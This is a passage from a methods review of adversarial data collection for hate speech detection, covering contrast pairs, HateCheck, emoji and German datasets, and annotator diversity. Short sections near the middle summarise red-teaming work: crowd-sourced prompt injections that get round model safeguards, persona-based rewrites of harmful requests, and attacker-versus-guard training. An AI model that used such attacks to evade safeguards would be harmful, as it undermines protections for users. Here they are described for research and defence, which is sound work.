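About 15,000 entries, half of those in rounds 2 to 4, are edited versions of other entries. Annotators changed each original text as little as possible while reversing its correct label. The original and the edited version form a contrast pair.

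*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) had proposed such edits as a better way to test language models. For example, if a tweet in the Waseem dataset were edited to remove the sexism but keep the word "football", a classifier that reacts to the word would still label the tweet sexist.

One of the paper's examples is a caption for a picture of two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the caption false. The paper uses a measure called contrast consistency, under which a model passes only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited texts than on the original tests. Making about 1,000 of these texts typically took an expert around a week.

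Vidgen's annotators had several ways to reverse a label. They could negate an attack ("Muslims are not a threat to the UK"), replace hostility with warmth ("It's wonderful having gay people round here"), or redirect an insult from a group of people to the local council. In the guidelines, the team asked for realistic, varied edits that clearly reversed the label, and only then for the edits to be as small as possible. In 18 cases the label did not change, and the team noticed too late to fix them.

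Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues recommend this because live feedback steers writers toward the quirks of one model, while contrast pairs are meant to mark the true boundary between the labels. More than a third of the project's data therefore comes from a technique other than the live-model method it is known for.

Contrast pairs can be used for training as well as testing, but if annotators usually make a text harmless by adding "not" or "wonderful", a classifier can learn their editing habits instead of the meaning of the text. Gardner and colleagues kept their edited texts out of training for a similar reason.

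The way the published data is divided is also flawed. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found that many pairs have one half in the training data and the other in the validation or test data. They had to remove 14.7% of the training texts to fix this. It is hard to say whether the overlap raised or lowered the original scores, because the near-copy in the training data has the opposite label. Keeping both halves of each contrast pair in the same split avoids this problem.

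### How far the model error rate fell

The error rate fell from 54.7% to 27.7%. Most of the drop came after one round of retraining, and the rate did not fall further between rounds 3 and 4.

The improvement was greater on harmless texts. In round 1 the target model, which had been trained on hundreds of thousands of older examples, misclassified 64.6% of the harmless entries annotators wrote and 49.2% of the hateful ones. By round 4 the figures were 23.7% and 31.7%. (The paper's text swaps the harmless and hateful figures in both rounds. Its table is correct, because only the table's order produces the round 1 total of 54.7%, and the rates for each type of hate confirm the round 4 figures.)

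Some kinds of hate remained much harder to detect than others. Over rounds 2 to 4, the target models missed 46.4% of subtle hate but only 18.2% of threats. They did worst on praise for hateful people, groups or events, missing 55.4%, although the dataset has only 207 such entries.

The model error rate is a poor measure of a model's quality, because it also depends on how good the annotators are at fooling the model. Vidgen and colleagues think the falling rate understates the model's improvement, since the annotators also grew more skilled. That is plausible, but part of the drop after round 1 may simply reflect less use of live feedback. Annotators had it for every entry in round 1, but for only half of the entries in each later round.

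Most texts in an adversarial dataset may not have fooled the model they were written against. Over the four rounds, the target models classified 63% of the entries correctly. The team kept all the entries, so a classifier trained on them learns from easy cases as well as hard ones.

### Which round helped most

Comparing models on the same test sets is fairer. After each round, Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of the entries for testing, about half of them written by annotators whose work did not appear in the training data. They then used macro F1 to measure how well models trained on different rounds did on each test set.

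| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Older datasets and round 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Round 2 only | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Adding round 1 examples to the training data doubled the score on the round 1 test but did not improve the scores on the round 3 and 4 tests. The model had learned to handle the tricks that annotators thought of on their own. Adding round 2 examples raised the round 4 score from 0.61 to 0.75, and adding round 3 examples raised it by only one more point.

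The most surprising result, in the last row, is that a model trained on round 2 alone, with about 8,000 texts, did as well on the tests for rounds 2 to 4 as one also trained on the older datasets and round 1. Once the model had the new examples, nearly half a million older ones added almost nothing to its performance on this kind of test.

Round 2 introduced the pivots and the contrast pairs, and it also balanced the labels by reducing the share of hateful entries from 65% to 50%. Because these changes happened at the same time, the study can't separate their effects. It does suggest that what annotators are asked to write matters more than how many rounds they go through.

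When a small new dataset is added to a large old one, the new examples can also have too little effect on training. The team therefore repeated them in the training data, and tried different numbers of copies after each round. The round 2 examples worked best with 100 copies. Without the extra copies of the round 1 and 2 examples, the score on the round 4 test was about three points lower.

### HateCheck as an outside test

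All these tests consist of texts by the same team, so Vidgen and colleagues also used *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which came from another project. *HateCheck* contains 3,728 short cases in 29 functional tests, each of which checks for one specific weakness. Eighteen tests cover ways to express hate, such as threats, slurs and misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" (the counterpart of "I hate immigrants"), "I had this queer feeling we were being watched" and "I really can't stand cauliflower".

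The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They produced most of the cases from templates, so that each of seven groups appears equally often. Five annotators labelled every case. If fewer than four gave a case the intended label, the team dropped it and every other case from the same template. They deliberately left out matters on which reasonable people disagree, such as hateful jokes.

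HateCheck therefore tests the basics, and the tools available in 2020 failed it. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 90% of the hateful cases but correctly passed only 48% of the harmless ones. It was right on 4% of the statements that negate hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages.

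Vidgen's first target model classified 60% of the HateCheck cases correctly, which is worse than labeling every case hateful, since 69% of them are. The round 4 target model classified 95% correctly, with similar accuracy on hateful cases (95%) and harmless ones (93%).

According to the paper, the pivots in round 2 target many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck, so the annotators were in effect writing training examples for that test. The two projects also shared two authors. Only 21 entries match a HateCheck case when capitalisation and punctuation are ignored, but differently worded texts can test the same thing.

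The round 1 model, which came before the pivots, got 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the harmless ones right, or about 84% overall. So roughly two thirds of the total gain did not come from the pivots. The rise from 67% to 93% on harmless cases is more doubtful, because it came after annotators had written thousands of texts with guidance that closely resembled the harmless tests.

A high HateCheck score also doesn't guarantee good performance on other tests. After round 1 the score rose by about 24 points, while performance on the round 4 test stayed at 0.61. Passing a functional test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness, and a classifier that handles short, clear sentences may still fail on longer, subtler ones. Röttger and colleagues warn of this limitation and intended HateCheck to supplement tests on real posts, not replace them.

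More recently, Paschalides and colleagues trained a small classifier on Vidgen's data, and it scored a macro F1 of 0.85 on HateCheck. The same classifier scored 0.27 and 0.33 when trained on two datasets of real posts. Written examples may teach distinctions that real posts rarely illustrate, or the classifier may score higher because HateCheck's examples are also written and resemble Vidgen's. Both are probably true, and HateCheck can't be used to separate the two effects.

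### Why the annotators agreed less

From round 2 on, between three and five people checked each original text that had fooled the model. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two labels are equally common, two people who label at random disagree half the time. An alpha of 0.815 then means two annotators disagree about 9% of the time, and 0.52 means about 24%.

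Annotator agreement (alpha) fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. The drop coincided with annotators starting to use real posts as inspiration. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the share of subtle hate also grew, and that people tend to disagree more about subtle hate.

But subtle hate can't account for most of the drop. Its share of hateful entries rose by nine percentage points between rounds 2 and 3, while, on the assumption above, disagreement rose by about 13 points. Even if annotators had disagreed roughly half the time on the additional subtle entries, that would explain fewer than five of those points. The share rose again in round 4, but alpha barely changed.

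Other changes probably contributed. Round 2 contained many formulaic sentences that were easy to judge, and the team banned them afterwards. Real posts rely on slang and shared assumptions that can make them ambiguous, and some of that ambiguity remains when an annotator rewrites them. The models were also improving, and when a model already handles the clear cases, the texts it still misclassifies are more often ones that people find difficult too. Kiela and colleagues cite a reading comprehension project in which human performance fell as the target models became stronger.

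Some of the apparent disagreement in the study may not be about whether a text is hateful. Annotators could flag a text because it seemed unrealistic or because they disagreed about the type or target of the hate, and the calculation counts every flag as a rejection of the label.

An alpha of 0.52 isn't unusual for this field. The paper cites 0.45 for a well-known set of Wikipedia comments, so the written examples may have become as ambiguous as real content. That makes them more realistic, but the method depends on catching a model in a clear mistake, which is hard to do when people can't agree on a text. A team that bases its writing on real posts will need more people to check each text and more of its experts' time.

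### Extending the method to emoji

The text rounds left classifiers weak on hate expressed with emoji, which annotators could exploit at once. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *HATEMOJI*, started from a classifier trained on the older datasets and all four rounds of Vidgen's data. It scored an F1 of 0.85 on the text tests but only 0.49 on new texts with emoji. Commercial tools had the same problem. Perspective recognised 98% of simple hateful statements when they named a group in words, but only 14% when an emoji replaced the name.

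Ten annotators wrote entries in three rounds over three weeks. Each entry had to be realistic, clearly hateful or clearly harmless, and contain at least one emoji. Two other annotators checked it, and an expert resolved disagreements. An annotator then made a contrast version, either by changing the emoji and keeping the words or by keeping the emoji and changing as few words as possible. This produced 5,912 entries, split equally between hate and non-hate.

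In the first emoji round, more than 60% of the original entries fooled the model, a higher rate than at the start of the text project. The error rate fell by 24 percentage points after retraining and by one more point after the next retraining.

The F1 scores followed the same pattern. One round of about 2,000 entries raised the score on emoji from 0.49 to 0.77, and the next two rounds left it at about 0.76. The test set has only 593 entries, so the small differences between the later models are not meaningful. Performance on text without emoji stayed at 0.84, which shows that learning to handle emoji did not make the model worse at text without them.

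The annotators kept finding new ways to attack the model. At first they replaced the names of groups, or letters inside slurs, with emoji. Once the model could handle that, they turned to irony and mockery, and entries with subtle hate rose from 74 in the first emoji round to 275 in the third. The model seems to have learned the simple substitutions quickly but improved little on sarcasm.

Agreement stayed high, at 0.90 to 0.91 for original entries, even as the hate became subtler. Kirk and colleagues used a different measure, Randolph's kappa, and counted flags differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Vidgen's. Still, they are evidence against the idea that subtle hate alone lowers agreement. The emoji annotators had studied real tweets in training but did not have to base each entry on a real post.

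This is encouraging evidence that a few thousand written examples can close a narrow, well-defined gap, but it is weaker evidence for running many rounds.

### How the target model shapes the data

An example that fools one model may not fool another. Both hate speech projects used one target model at a time, so their annotators may have spent much of their effort on weaknesses peculiar to RoBERTa or to DeBERTa, the model Kirk and colleagues used. One remedy is to have annotators fool several different models at once, as Kiela and colleagues did in a project on logical inference that combined two models with different designs.

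Neither hate speech study included a group of annotators who wrote original texts under the same instructions but without a live model, so it is impossible to say how much the live feedback contributed beyond good instructions, trained writers and contrast pairs. Vidgen and colleagues report that annotators changed tactics in response to the model's verdicts, much as people trying to evade moderation do, which is a good reason to expect some benefit. But the one round that clearly made a large difference also introduced two other improvements.

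Adversarial examples also go out of date as models improve. Paschalides and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by giving it the dataset's definition of hate without training it on the dataset's examples. It scored a macro F1 of 0.90 on Vidgen's test data and 0.98 on HateCheck, but only 0.68 on a set of real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Differences in labelling may explain much of that gap, and the model's original training data may have included some of the test data. Even so, the two written tests no longer show much about where the strongest models fail.

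Stronger target models also slow the work. In the later rounds of an earlier project on logical inference, fewer than one in ten of crowd workers' attempts produced a confirmed model error. Kiela and colleagues predicted that the task would increasingly need experts who know how language models fail.

### Current uses of the method

Developers of large language models now use much the same cycle in adversarial training, where they create attacks and train a model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as an important way to reduce misuse. People still write many of these attacks. Participants in one crowd-sourced exercise produced more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. The report also found that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time against newly released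 models.

Language models can also write the examples in place of annotators. In *WARD* (2026), which trains a guard for AI agents that browse the web, one model writes attacks, a validator rejects the invalid ones, and the guard trains on the valid attacks it failed to catch. *FORK* (2026) similarly sets an attacking model against a guard. On its training cases, the average success rate of attacks fell from 51% to 33% over the guard's first two updates and then levelled off, much as the gains did in the emoji project.

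## Getting variety from a small number of writers

The 20 annotators on Vidgen's project wrote 41,255 entries, or about 2,000 each. Few people can think of 2,000 different ways to confuse a classifier, so writers reuse whatever works, and the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

### Why writers repeat themselves

In round 2, some of these annotators reused a sentence pattern such as "[group] are [insult]" and changed only the group. Vidgen and colleagues discussed this with them and found two motives. The annotators wanted to cover many groups, which is reasonable because a classifier should protect all of them. They also wanted to fool the model as often as possible, and a sentence that has just worked for one group will probably work for the next. Trying a new idea is riskier, since about two thirds of the entries in that round failed to fool the model.

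If a model trains on hundreds of these sentences with the same structure and label, it can learn that the structure means hate. It will then label them all correctly without learning anything about other kinds of hate. The team banned such sentences after round 2. HateCheck also uses templates, but this is less of a problem because nobody is supposed to train on it, and identical wording allows a fair comparison between groups.

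In round 2, the team assigned 22 types of tricky text so that annotators would use different tricks, but some of the resulting entries were unrealistic. One type called for rare words, and the paper's example describes a group as "sour misanthropes". Hardly anyone would post that insult, though a classifier may well miss it.

### Mental shortcuts

Repetition also saves effort. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) looked for signs of mental shortcuts in 1,225 multiple-choice questions that 73 crowd workers wrote about short Wikipedia passages. The study recorded how long each worker took and which keys they pressed, and checked whether they copied words from the passage, reused the same wording across questions, listed the correct answer first, or took it from the passage's first or last sentence.

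Forty-nine of the writers then took psychological tests made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Their scores correlated moderately with several of the signs, which suggests that the signs reflect a general tendency to take shortcuts.

Questions from the writers who took the most shortcuts were less often valid, and models could more easily answer them without the information they were meant to require. A model that never saw the passages answered 42% of all the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

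Shortcuts also affected training. Models answered 83.8% of other people's questions correctly when trained on questions from the third of writers who copied most, and 86.9% when trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers. Reusing the same wording, however, made no real difference (86.9% against 86.6%), so the study is better evidence against copying than against repetition. The writers didn't take more shortcuts as they went along, but they produced only about 17 questions each, which is weak evidence about someone who writes hate speech examples for weeks.

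### Four ways to help writers

In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) started from the view that individual annotators have limited creativity. They ran four rounds of writing against a live model, trying a different method in each, and produced GAHD, a German hate speech dataset with 10,996 examples. Their first target model, a German language model with about 335 million parameters, had been trained on about 5,200 real tweets and newspaper comments. Seven annotators took part, and two more joined for round 4.

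| Round | What annotators did | Examples | Hateful | Share that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote without guidance | 2,175 | 46.0% | 41.3% |
| 2 | Checked translated English examples and wrote a few of their own | 4,134 | 73.6% | Nearly all translations, 34.5% of their own |
| 3 | Checked news sentences that the model had flagged | 3,227 | 1.5% | Nearly all |
| 4 | Edited earlier examples to reverse the label and wrote a few new ones | 1,460 | 39.4% | 37.8% of edited examples, 31.3% of new ones |

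The researchers selected the texts in rounds 2 and 3 because the model had got them wrong, so the very high rates in those rounds do not mean that the annotators were especially good at fooling it.

For round 2, they ran Vidgen's English entries through Google Translate and gave annotators the translations that the target model misclassified. This is a fast way to collect clever examples, because other people have already thought of them. Annotators approved 3,996 translations. They could also write new entries inspired by the translations, but produced only 138.

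A drawback of translation is that it imports another culture's targets. One approved entry celebrates the COVID-19 death rate among Black Americans, an unlikely subject for a German post. Google Translate also left some English slurs untranslated, and the researchers kept them, reasoning that German speakers use them too.

Round 3 relied on the assumption that newspapers rarely publish hate speech, so a news sentence that the model flags is probably a false positive. The model flagged 8,056 of one million sentences, and annotators started with those it was most confident about. Only 48 of the 3,227 sentences in the final dataset are hateful. The method supplies plenty of real, harmless text that the model wrongly flags but reveals almost nothing about the hate that the model misses. Journalists also write differently from people arguing online.

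In round 4, each annotator received about 300 earlier examples that the model had misclassified or been unsure about. They edited 1,253 of these to make contrast pairs. Editing meant that annotators didn't have to think of subjects, but it also added few new ones to the dataset. The round was also a useful second check on the older data. Annotators disputed 132 labels and flagged 154 texts, mostly because they were too vague or incomplete to understand. The researchers kept most of the unclear texts, including one that translates as "She Christmas month", as non-hateful examples.

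### Which kind of help worked best

After the model was trained on all four rounds, its macro F1 rose by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD's test set and the German version of HateCheck. On GAHD it went from 0.62 to 0.82. Performance on real posts and comments fell slightly.

The gain on GAHD comes partly from how the researchers built the dataset. Much of the test set consists of texts that an earlier version of the model had misclassified, so a model without the new training data was bound to do badly on them. HateCheck is a fairer test, although the translated examples come from a project that targeted many of the same weaknesses.

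Most of the improvement on HateCheck was on harmless text. The original model correctly classified only 36% of neutral statements that mention a protected group, while the final model correctly classified 94%.

The rounds differ in size, so the researchers also ran comparisons that each added 800 examples to the original training data, taken either from one round or at random from all four. The table shows accuracy on HateCheck as a whole and on two of its tests.

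| Examples added | All of HateCheck | Neutral statements about protected groups | Direct threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% | 94% |
| 800 from round 1 (unguided) | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| 800 from round 2 (translations) | 78% | 4% | 99% |
| 800 from round 3 (news) | 75% | 81% | 67% |
| 800 from round 4 (contrast pairs) | 78% | 94% | 56% |
| 800 from all rounds | 87% | 91% | 87% |
| All 7,701 training examples | 89% | 94% | 94% |

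From the results on all their test sets, Goldzycher and colleagues concluded that the two hand-written rounds, 1 and 4, helped more than the two in which annotators mainly checked existing text. On HateCheck, single rounds differed little, and the mixture scored far higher than any of them. With about a tenth of the data, it achieved four fifths of the gain from the full training set.

One reason is that some rounds have unbalanced labels. Translations are mostly hateful, and a model trained on them flagged nearly every neutral mention of a protected group. News sentences are nearly all harmless, and the model trained on them missed a third of threats. But balance can't be the whole explanation. Round 1's labels were about as balanced as the mixture's, yet round 1 raised accuracy by only three points, compared with ten for the mixture. Variety in how the examples came about seems to have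 helped too.

The comparison is probably unfair to contrast pairs. Most of the texts that annotators edited in round 4 come from earlier rounds, so a sample from round 4 alone contains many edited versions without their originals, and a model can't learn from the contrast between two texts if it sees only one of them.

Schneider and Goldzycher (2024) point out in the project's final report, *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, that a hand-written example helps the model more than a checked one but takes more work, so checked examples can help as much or more for the same amount of work. They also describe an earlier run of the experiments in which adding round 4 had almost no effect on the GAHD test, whereas every round clearly helped in the published paper. The benefit of round 4 may be small enough to depend on the details of the run.

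### Suggestions from language models

Language models can offer writers ideas as they work. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tried this with crowd workers who wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and earned a bonus whenever a target model answered wrongly. A second model suggested questions, which the workers could accept, edit or reject. The team compared 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 questions with each.

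Without suggestions, 1.9% of questions fooled the target model, and each success took about 81 minutes of work. In the fastest version, the system suggested answers as well as questions that the target model had already failed. With these suggestions, 9.5% of questions fooled the model, and each success took about 11 minutes.

The questions from this fastest version were not better training data overall. Models trained on them scored higher on the two hardest tests than models trained on unassisted adversarial questions, but lower on the other three, including a broad collection of questions from other datasets (55.2 against 58.8). The paper treats how often writers fool the model as a sign of diversity, but a writer who repeats one successful trick will also fool it often.

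*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on ideas, though from fewer people. In the study, 11 practitioners used a tool for red teaming, the practice of trying to make an AI system produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. Users described an imaginary person, and a language model rewrote harmful requests in that person's voice and suggested further changes. Several participants said the suggestions broke them out of repetitive patterns, even when they did not follow them. One saw a suggestion to mention the character's technical skills and instead invented a researcher who lacked technical support and urgently needed to finish a job.

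People who edited the model's prompts more tended to have a larger number of successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who created more characters tended to have fewer (−0.68). With only 11 people, these figures are very uncertain. Everyone worked without help first and with the full tool last, so practice may explain some of the tool's apparent benefit.

Participants did not think the prompts were realistic enough to use as they were. One said most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than its members speaking. That matters for hate speech data, which needs harmless examples of how people talk about their own group, including their use of reclaimed slurs.

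Suggestions from a language model could also make different writers' entries more alike. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten language models with stories people had written for the same prompts from a Reddit forum. The human stories were consistently less similar to each other than the models' stories were. If every annotator takes ideas from the same model, their entries may become more alike too. None of these studies tested this for safety data, but a sensible precaution is to have annotators write unaided first and ask for suggestions only when they are stuck.

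### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the near-duplicate rate, the share of entries that match another entry apart from capitals and punctuation. In the unguided round of GAHD, 34 of 2,209 entries (1.5%) were near-duplicates. This measure misses sentences that follow the same fill-in-the-blank template, because changing one word avoids a match.

Self-BLEU catches those sentences by measuring how many words the texts in a set share. There are several versions. Deng and colleagues compare the prompts in pairs, count the share of single words that each pair has in common, and turn the average into a score:

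diversity score = 1 − Self-BLEU

The third measure is coverage of a grid, with a row for each target and a column for each type of abuse. A team counts how many cells contain at least a minimum number of entries, which can be as low as one.

Suppose two annotators each write four insults, with professions standing in for protected groups. A grid of three professions (plumbers, bankers and dentists) and two types of abuse (insults and threats) has six cells.

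- Annotator A writes "Plumbers are lazy", "Bankers are lazy", "Dentists are lazy" and "Plumbers are lazy!"
- Annotator B writes "Plumbers are lazy", "No plumber ever finishes anything", "People who fix pipes nap all day" and "My tap dripped for months thanks to that trade".

A's four sentences form six pairs. Five of the pairs share two words out of three, and the pair about plumbers shares all three. Self-BLEU is therefore (5 × 2/3 + 1) / 6 = 0.72. No two of B's sentences share a word, because the measure counts "plumber" and "plumbers" as different.

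| Measure | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.72 | 0 |
| Diversity score | 0.28 | 1 |
| Grid cells filled | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Writer B's wording is far more varied than Writer A's, but B's four examples are all about the same thing. Writer A covers every profession by reusing a single sentence. Neither has written a threat, and only the grid shows that gap.

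Vidgen's data has large gaps when arranged in a grid of target groups and types of hate. The team gave annotators a list of 29 groups to focus on and recorded five types of hate, which makes 145 cells. Of the 15,065 hateful entries in rounds 2 to 4, 66% are direct attacks or insults. The 207 entries that praise hateful people or events would come to only about seven per group if spread evenly. The number of threats fell from 376 in round 2 to 82 in round 4, after annotators began working from real posts, perhaps because moderators had already removed the worst posts.

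Software can also sort a dataset into topics automatically, but the number of topics is a poor measure of variety. The published GAHD paper reports 22 topics, with about 3,700 texts not assigned to any of them. The project's final report used the same tools on the same dataset and found eight topics, with more than 7,000 texts unassigned. The list of topics is still useful for spotting gaps. Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of variety, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists consistent measures of diversity and realism as future work.

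A team can fill gaps in the grid by changing its instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people. Some instructions just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories. The researchers argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, so the organisers choose its coverage.

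They also reworded instructions from five real exercises and gave them to an AI attacker, which generated 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those with definitions of harm led to fewer. But the five original sets of instructions differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which feature mattered. The experiment also measured success rather than variety, and people may respond differently from a language model. A team that hires human writers would do better to test two or three versions of its instructions on a small scale and compare the results on the grid.

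All these measures are more useful when calculated for each writer separately and while a round is still running. An average for the whole dataset can hide one annotator who has written the same sentence 300 times, and by the end of the round it is too late to give that person a different assignment.

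## How the size and make-up of the annotator pool shape the data

Annotators who label sampled posts or prompts can affect only the labels. If a team doubts their judgement, it can have other people relabel the same posts, even years later. Annotators who write examples decide both the text and the label. Checkers can correct a wrong label, but they can't supply insults, jokes and situations that no writer thought of, and they rarely remove a writer's habits of phrasing.

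An annotator's writing habits matter when they correlate with a label. If one annotator writes mostly hateful entries and often ends them with "just saying", a classifier can learn that the phrase is a sign of hate. It will then do well on that annotator's other entries and worse on the same insults from anyone else.

### Testing models on unfamiliar writers

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this effect in three datasets written by crowd workers. For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on science facts, and for CommonsenseQA they wrote questions about everyday knowledge. The workers wrote text to order, as annotators do for a safety dataset, although none of these three is a safety dataset.

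The researchers trained the language model BERT on each dataset and ran three main experiments. First, they added the writer's ID to every example. Second, they trained the model to predict from the text alone which of the five most productive writers, if any, had written it. Third, they tested the model on annotators whose examples appeared only in the test set. For each dataset, they held out five different groups of five less productive writers and compared the model's accuracy on each group's examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

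| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Top five writers' share of examples | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without writer ID | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with writer ID | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| F1 for recognising top writers | Below 0.5 | 0.8 for the most productive | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Change in accuracy on held-out groups, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

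Giving the model the writer's ID improved its performance on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The model also easily identified CommonsenseQA's top writers, so it could infer much of this information without an ID.

The clearest result is for OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell by at least 12 points for every held-out group. The CommonsenseQA results are too noisy to interpret because the held-out test sets contained only about 45 to 100 questions each and scores varied widely between repeated runs.

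When Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, accuracy rose in about half the cases. This could be because some people write easier questions, so it doesn't show that the model had learned to handle new writers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the top writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, whereas it should have changed little if their questions were just hard. It barely changed for MNLI.

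Some of that gain may come from subject matter, since a person who writes hundreds of questions probably returns to the same topics. This is much the same problem for a dataset builder, because the test score still depends on whether the model was trained on examples from the same annotators. The MNLI results show that the problem is avoidable. MNLI is far larger than the other two datasets, and a smaller share of it comes from its most prolific writers, but the study doesn't establish which of those differences prevents the problem.

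### Held-out annotators in hate speech data

Vidgen and colleagues found the same effect in round 2, when they had ten annotators. The model did well when everyone who wrote test entries had also written training entries. When the team held out some annotators' work, performance "dropped substantially", though the paper gives no figure. For this reason, about half of each test set comes from annotators who wrote no training entries, between one and four people per round.

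Other results in the paper allow a rough estimate of the drop. Each round also had a validation set, used for tuning, which came only from annotators who also contributed to the training data. The table compares macro F1 on the two sets for models trained on a single round.

| Training and test round | Validation set (familiar writers) | Test set (about half unfamiliar) | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
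| Round 1 | 0.957 | 0.922 | 3.5 |
| Round 2 | 0.844 | 0.765 | 7.8 |
| Round 3 | 0.755 | 0.741 | 1.4 |
| Round 4 | 0.725 | 0.696 | 2.9 |

In round 2 the score fell by about eight points. Only half of the test entries came from writers who were not in the training data, so the drop on those entries alone may have been about 16 points. The test set was not much harder in general, since models trained only on one of the other rounds scored between one point higher and 3.4 points lower on it than on the round 2 validation set. The validation scores are slightly inflated because the team used that set to decide when to stop training.

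The drop was much smaller in rounds 3 and 4, after the team banned fill-in-the-blank sentences and told annotators to start from real posts. Both changes should make personal habits less obvious. But so few people were held out that the difference may also depend on who they were. A team can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the test with different annotators held out each time and reporting the range of scores.

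### Why headcount misleads

The number of people in a pool reveals little if a few of them do most of the writing. A better measure is the effective number of writers:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

p is each writer's share of the examples, and Σp² is the sum of the squared shares, which is also the chance that two examples picked at random have the same author. If ten writers contribute equally, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the effective number of writers, 1/Σp², is 10. If two people write 30% each and eight write 5% each, the sum is 2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.2, so the examples are as concentrated as if five people had shared the work equally.

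Geva and colleagues report the shares of the top five writers in each dataset, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on the effective number of writers by assuming that everyone else contributed equally. The effective number is at most 12 for OpenBookQA's 84 writers, 10 for CommonsenseQA's 132, and 67 for MNLI's 380. Training on a few of a writer's examples raised accuracy greatly on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, the two datasets with low effective numbers.

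Vidgen's pool of 20 is also effectively smaller, because ten annotators worked for 12 weeks and the other ten only for the final four. If output was proportional to time, the effective number of annotators is 16. Hours also varied from person to person, so the true figure is probably lower. Readers can calculate it from the published data, which includes an ID for each annotator.

Calculating the effective number for each label and type of hate is also useful, because a pool can look balanced overall while one person writes most of the threats. Sampled data can have the same problem. If one account wrote 99% of a dataset's racist tweets, the effective number of authors for racism is 1.02.

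The measure is limited because it counts people rather than ideas. Ten writers who contribute equally count as ten even if they are all students from the same town. Annotators who talk to each other may also share tricks that work, and Vidgen's team held daily meetings.

### Who wrote Vidgen's dataset

Of the 20 annotators, 65% were women. Sixty-five per cent were aged 18 to 29, and the rest were in their thirties. Sixty per cent were British, and 70% had a master's or research degree. Seventy per cent identified as white, 20% as Middle Eastern and 10% as having two or more ethnicities. All had seen other people receive abuse online, and 55% had been targets themselves.

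These percentages mean that at most two annotators can have been Black, and only as part of a mixed background, yet Black people are the most common target in the dataset, with 2,278 entries. Annotators could learn how racists write from hateful websites, but they had much less first-hand knowledge of how Black people talk among themselves, so harmless entries with reclaimed slurs or African American English are a likely weak point. Nobody in the pool was over 39, and its British majority may have favoured British slang and politics. The paper doesn't give the annotators' religion, sexuality or disability status, although these define many of the target groups.

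The annotators had less influence over what the project leaders decided. The leaders chose the definition of hate and the list of groups to cover. They also ruled that attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals did not count as hate. A more varied pool would have applied the same rule, so someone who disagrees with it is disagreeing with the guidelines.

The annotators' own experience of abuse may have helped them write realistic entries or notice subtle insults, but the paper does not compare the 11 who had been targets with the other nine.

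### How labellers' beliefs change the labels

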